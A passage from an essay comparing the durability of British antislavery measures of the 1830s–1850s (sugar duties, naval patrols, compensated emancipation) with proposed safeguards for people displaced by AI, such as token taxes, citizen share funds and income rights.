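| From August 1846 | 14 | 21 | 21 |

In August 1846 the extra duty on slave-grown sugar fell from just over fivepence a pound to three quarters of a penny, and later cuts removed the rest.

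By then the preference had become expensive. Many freed people had left the cane fields, West Indian supplies had shrunk, and the price of sugar in Britain was the highest in twenty years. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that higher sugar prices cost 0.24 percent of national income a year, averaged over sixty years. If nearly all of that cost fell between 1835 and 1846, consumers lost about 1.2 percent of national income a year during that period.

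Politicians changed sides over the duty. In 1841 the Conservative leader, Robert Peel, had helped the abolitionists defeat a Whig plan to admit slave-grown sugar. As prime minister, according to a speaker in an 1850 Hansard debate, he lowered the duty on free-grown foreign sugar but "jealously" excluded slave-grown sugar. After his government fell in June 1846, his Whig successor, Lord John Russell, proposed to treat all foreign sugar alike. Peel now argued that competition with free labor was the only way to defeat slavery. The Commons passed the measure 265 to 135. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society had defended the duty alongside the planters its members had once fought. Blackburn thinks this alliance held off the free traders for a few years.

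The abolitionists now faced a popular movement on the other side, the Anti-Corn Law League, which campaigned against duties on imported grain. The League copied the abolitionists' methods and presented free trade as a moral cause. In *The Anti-Corn Law League and British Anti-Slavery in Transatlantic Perspective, 1838–1846* (2009), Simon Morgan argues that the League's victory in 1846 helped weaken antislavery as a popular movement.

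Free traders also had some good arguments. Britain already bought slave-grown cotton, coffee and tobacco, as one speaker in Hansard pointed out, so excluding only sugar looked inconsistent. They could also cite the abolitionist Buxton, who had told Parliament in 1833 that free labor was cheaper than slave labor. If he was right, free workers needed no tariff. Huzzey (2010), in *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain*, describes the dispute as a split between two antislavery beliefs that had coexisted. Some people thought slavery was both wrong and less productive, while others thought it could be profitable but that God would punish it in other ways. Buxton's claim had helped win emancipation, but it made the tariff harder to defend when free-grown sugar turned out to cost more.

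Lord George Bentinck, who led the defense of the duty, claimed that nobody in England except the free traders would object to paying an extra penny a pound. Based on his own estimate of national consumption, that penny came to about eight shillings a year for an average family of five, or most of a week's pay for a farm laborer.

British consumers gained from the change, and Absell attributes more than half of their gain to Cuban and Brazilian sugar. Colonial workers bore part of the cost. Earl Grey, the Colonial Secretary, who as Lord Howick had called for complete emancipation in 1833, wrote in 1848 that any resulting drop in colonial sugar prices "must fall mainly on the labourers employed in the colonies". In Antigua, which like Barbados had little spare land for people to farm instead, daily pay for field work dropped from 1s 10d to 6d. Workers in British Guiana, Grenada and Tobago resisted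 cuts more successfully. The Act was not the only cause of the distress. In an 1848 debate in Hansard, a speaker quoted John Innes, an experienced witness, who thought people blamed the Act for too much.

The change probably also increased demand for enslaved workers abroad. Kaufmann and Pape write that by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa, close to the record set in the 1780s, largely because the preference had ended. Absell is more cautious because the evidence on production is thin. British consuls reported that sugar exports from Pernambuco, in Brazil, rose from 40,000 to 61,000 tons soon after the duty fell, but a good harvest had helped.

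### Why the patrols outlasted the tariff

The navy's West Africa squadron grew in the same years. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, it had fewer than ten ships on station before 1835, about fifteen from 1835 to 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Blackburn thinks politicians offered the gunboats as compensation for cheap sugar. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society wanted neither the gunboats nor the cheap sugar. It opposed the use of force and pointed out that the squadron was failing to stop the slave trade.

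In March 1850 William Hutt, who had promised the voters of Hull emancipation in 1832, asked the Commons to end the patrols. Russell warned his party that he would resign if the motion passed, and it failed. In May the House voted on the sugar duties. Huzzey compares how 331 members voted on the two questions:

| | For the patrols | Against the patrols |
|---|---|---|
| For free trade in sugar | 155 | 44 |
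| For protecting colonial sugar | 45 | 87 |

Only 45 members, or 14 percent, supported both of these costly measures against slavery. Two thirds of those who wanted to protect colonial sugar also wanted to bring the ships home. Some of them may have opposed slavery but objected to force, while others were probably defending planters or voting against the government. Party loyalty must also explain some of the support for the patrols, although Gwee and Tan found that principle was the main factor in those votes.

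National pride gave the patrols support that a customs duty could not attract, and withdrawing the ships would have meant admitting failure in public. Before 1807 the navy had protected British slave traders. Burroughs (2015), in *Slave-trade suppression and the culture of anti-slavery in nineteenth-century Britain*, describes how pursuing slave ships let Britons see their nation as redeemed. In a popular play of 1835, a man forced into the navy complains that his country treats him as a slave, then discovers his sense of duty when he frees Africans from a slave ship. Charlotte Yonge's novel *The Daisy Chain* (1856) makes an officer of the squadron a romantic hero.

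### Racial attitudes by mid-century

People could take pride in freeing Africans without respecting them, and by 1850 racial contempt was becoming more open. In 1849 Thomas Carlyle published an essay that mocked freed people in the Caribbean as idle and argued for forcing them to work. John Stuart Mill soon attacked it in print. In *The Races of Men* (1850), the anatomist Robert Knox claimed that race explained nearly everything in history. Falling sugar output encouraged such views, because people who had expected free labor to outproduce slavery could blame the workers' race. Burroughs calls racial science both a cause and a symptom of declining support for the patrols.

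The hostility to slavery that Huzzey finds in these years could coexist with growing racism, because someone could despise black people and still believe that nobody should own them. Racism did more damage to protections that depended on concern for freed people's welfare. Huzzey concludes from the sugar dispute that most Britons saw little connection between antislavery and the welfare of freed people. From 1866, Britain governed Jamaica without an elected assembly.

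### What made some measures last

| | Legal freedom | Naval patrols | Sugar preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | Almost none after compensation | Small, and mostly within the naval budget | Large, and visible in the price of sugar |
| Who lost by it | Slave owners, whom Parliament had paid | Taxpayers, and admirals who wanted the ships elsewhere | Everyone who bought sugar |
| How Britain could undo it | By enslaving hundreds of thousands of free people | By ordering the ships home | By changing a tax |
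| National pride | Strong | Strong | Weak |

The patrols show that a measure can last even when it needs yearly funding and a government could end it with an order. But they were much cheaper than the sugar preference, and no mass movement opposed them. They also had an end point, since Britain could stop once other countries gave up the trade. Upkeep for economically superfluous people would have no such end point and would cost far more than the patrols did.

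Compensating slave owners may have helped make legal freedom permanent. France paid them nothing when it abolished slavery in 1794, and Napoleon restored slavery eight years later. France abolished slavery again in 1848, this time with compensation, and that abolition lasted. But France had also changed a great deal in between, so the comparison is only suggestive. The three British measures differed in four ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered most.

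### A tax on AI use

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often bill customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, argue for research on a tax that would add a percentage to the bill. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

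AI companies could underreport their tokens, so under the plan, the cloud firms that run their models would check the counts. A cloud firm would first try to verify the reported count from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show auditors how its model had produced the text. Irwin and colleagues admit that only this last method would work today. They also worry that companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers, and that the United States could threaten tariffs against countries that taxed its firms, as it did over digital services taxes. In response, they propose tracking advanced chips and having groups of countries act together.

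The tax would apply only to final consumers. A family would pay it on a chatbot subscription, but a car maker that replaced its designers with AI would not. If most AI works inside businesses, governments would also have to tax the goods it helps to produce.

A legislature could repeal the tax like any other, and AI companies and their customers would have reason to ask for repeal. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the tax could be delayed until AI profits become very large. The delay would make it easier to pass, but the companies would have to start paying when they had the most power to resist.

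On the other hand, finance ministries would defend a tax that brought in money. Britain kept taxing sugar until 1874, twenty years after it stopped favoring colonial sugar. A token tax could survive in the same way while the government spent less and less of the revenue on displaced people. The tax would also give the state an income that did not depend on its citizens' work, much as oil does.

### Shares in the AI economy

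In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and be required to pay a set percentage directly to citizens. Alaska has made similar payments from an oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the yearly payment. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. This happened even though Alaskans could vote and most adults had jobs.

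Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, because a government would have to confiscate property from millions of people. In 1833 Parliament's reluctance to take property without payment protected slave owners, and the same reluctance could protect small shareholders. Courts already enforce share ownership. The government would first have to buy the shares from their present owners or take them as tax, which would be easier before AI companies controlled most of the economy.

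People can also sell what they own. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who were building up large holdings. Banning sales would prevent this for as long as later governments kept the ban.

### A constitutional right to an income

Drago and Laine also mention constitutional requirements that governments meet basic needs. Courts would enforce these requirements, and repealing them would usually take more than an ordinary majority. But courts depend on governments to provide the money. South Africa's constitution promises access to housing within the state's available resources. In 2000 its Constitutional Court ruled in favor of Irene Grootboom, who lived in a shack settlement, and found the government's housing program inadequate. She was still living in a shack when she died in 2008. Drago and Laine want faster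 courts too, since a government using AI could act long before judges ruled.

The wording of the right would matter because a fixed sum loses value as prices rise, and a government can let that happen without a vote. American Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, so Congress would have to cut them openly.

National pride could help protect an income right too. Many Britons are proud of the National Health Service, and no government has abolished it, although it costs far more each year than the patrols ever did. But its patients include the workers and taxpayers who keep it running.

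### Technology that keeps people useful

Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone would be stable, so they also want to postpone the loss of leverage. They would put more effort into AI tools that help people work and less into agents that replace them. For example, a small business could train a model on its local knowledge, or a person could have an agent that follows their judgment and earns them income. Companies would then have a reason to invest in people without any law requiring it.

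A competitor could end this protection by building a cheaper system that needed no people, even though no legislature could repeal it. Drago and Laine accept that it would be temporary. They wrote in 2025 that long tasks were among the things AI did worst, but agents have improved quickly since then, so the protection may end sooner than they hoped.

Many freed Jamaicans benefited from a period like this. After 1838 they bought land with their wages, which turned temporary bargaining power into property before sugar prices fell. Antiguans had much less chance to do so.

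### Promises by AI owners

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. A donor can break such a pledge and keep the money, risking mainly his reputation, unless he has signed a binding contract or given the shares to a charity that cannot return them. Donors also choose who benefits, and they may prefer medical research to incomes for displaced workers.

Gifts would be a poor way to fund people's upkeep. Giving every American $20,000 a year from an endowment that pays out 4 percent annually would take about $170 trillion, close to the total wealth of American households in 2025. Pledged money might achieve more by paying for political campaigns, as donations did when the antislavery movement hired lecturers in 1831.

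### Whether a state could rewrite everything

A government that had automated its police and no longer needed its citizens could repeal a tax, empty a fund or ignore a court. The emir of Kuwait suspended parts of his country's constitution in 2024 even though he still needed citizens as soldiers and officials. Laws alone cannot prevent such acts, because they work only while the people or machines that carry out orders follow the law.

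Drago and Laine reply that early commitments affect who holds power later. If millions of people own shares, data and AI systems before their work loses its value, anyone who wants to dispossess them will face many owners instead of a few companies. A longer transition would also give voters more time to organise.

Emancipation worked partly by changing slave owners' interests. Once Parliament had bought them out, they no longer had human property to defend, and they could get cheap labor through rents and contracts. The sugar preference did not change anyone's interests in this way. British families still wanted cheap sugar, and Cuban planters still wanted to sell it to them.

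But people may have too little power to defend their early gains. Freed Jamaicans were gaining enough influence in their assembly to worry the planters. They still couldn't stop the planters when the assembly began charging a fee to vote and, a few years later, abolished itself.

Drago and Laine's reply is therefore more convincing for measures that give people some control over AI than for those that only send them money. Citizens with voting shares in an AI company could help decide whom its systems obey. Scattered small shareholders rarely control companies today, so these citizens would need a way to vote together, such as a fund whose managers they elected.
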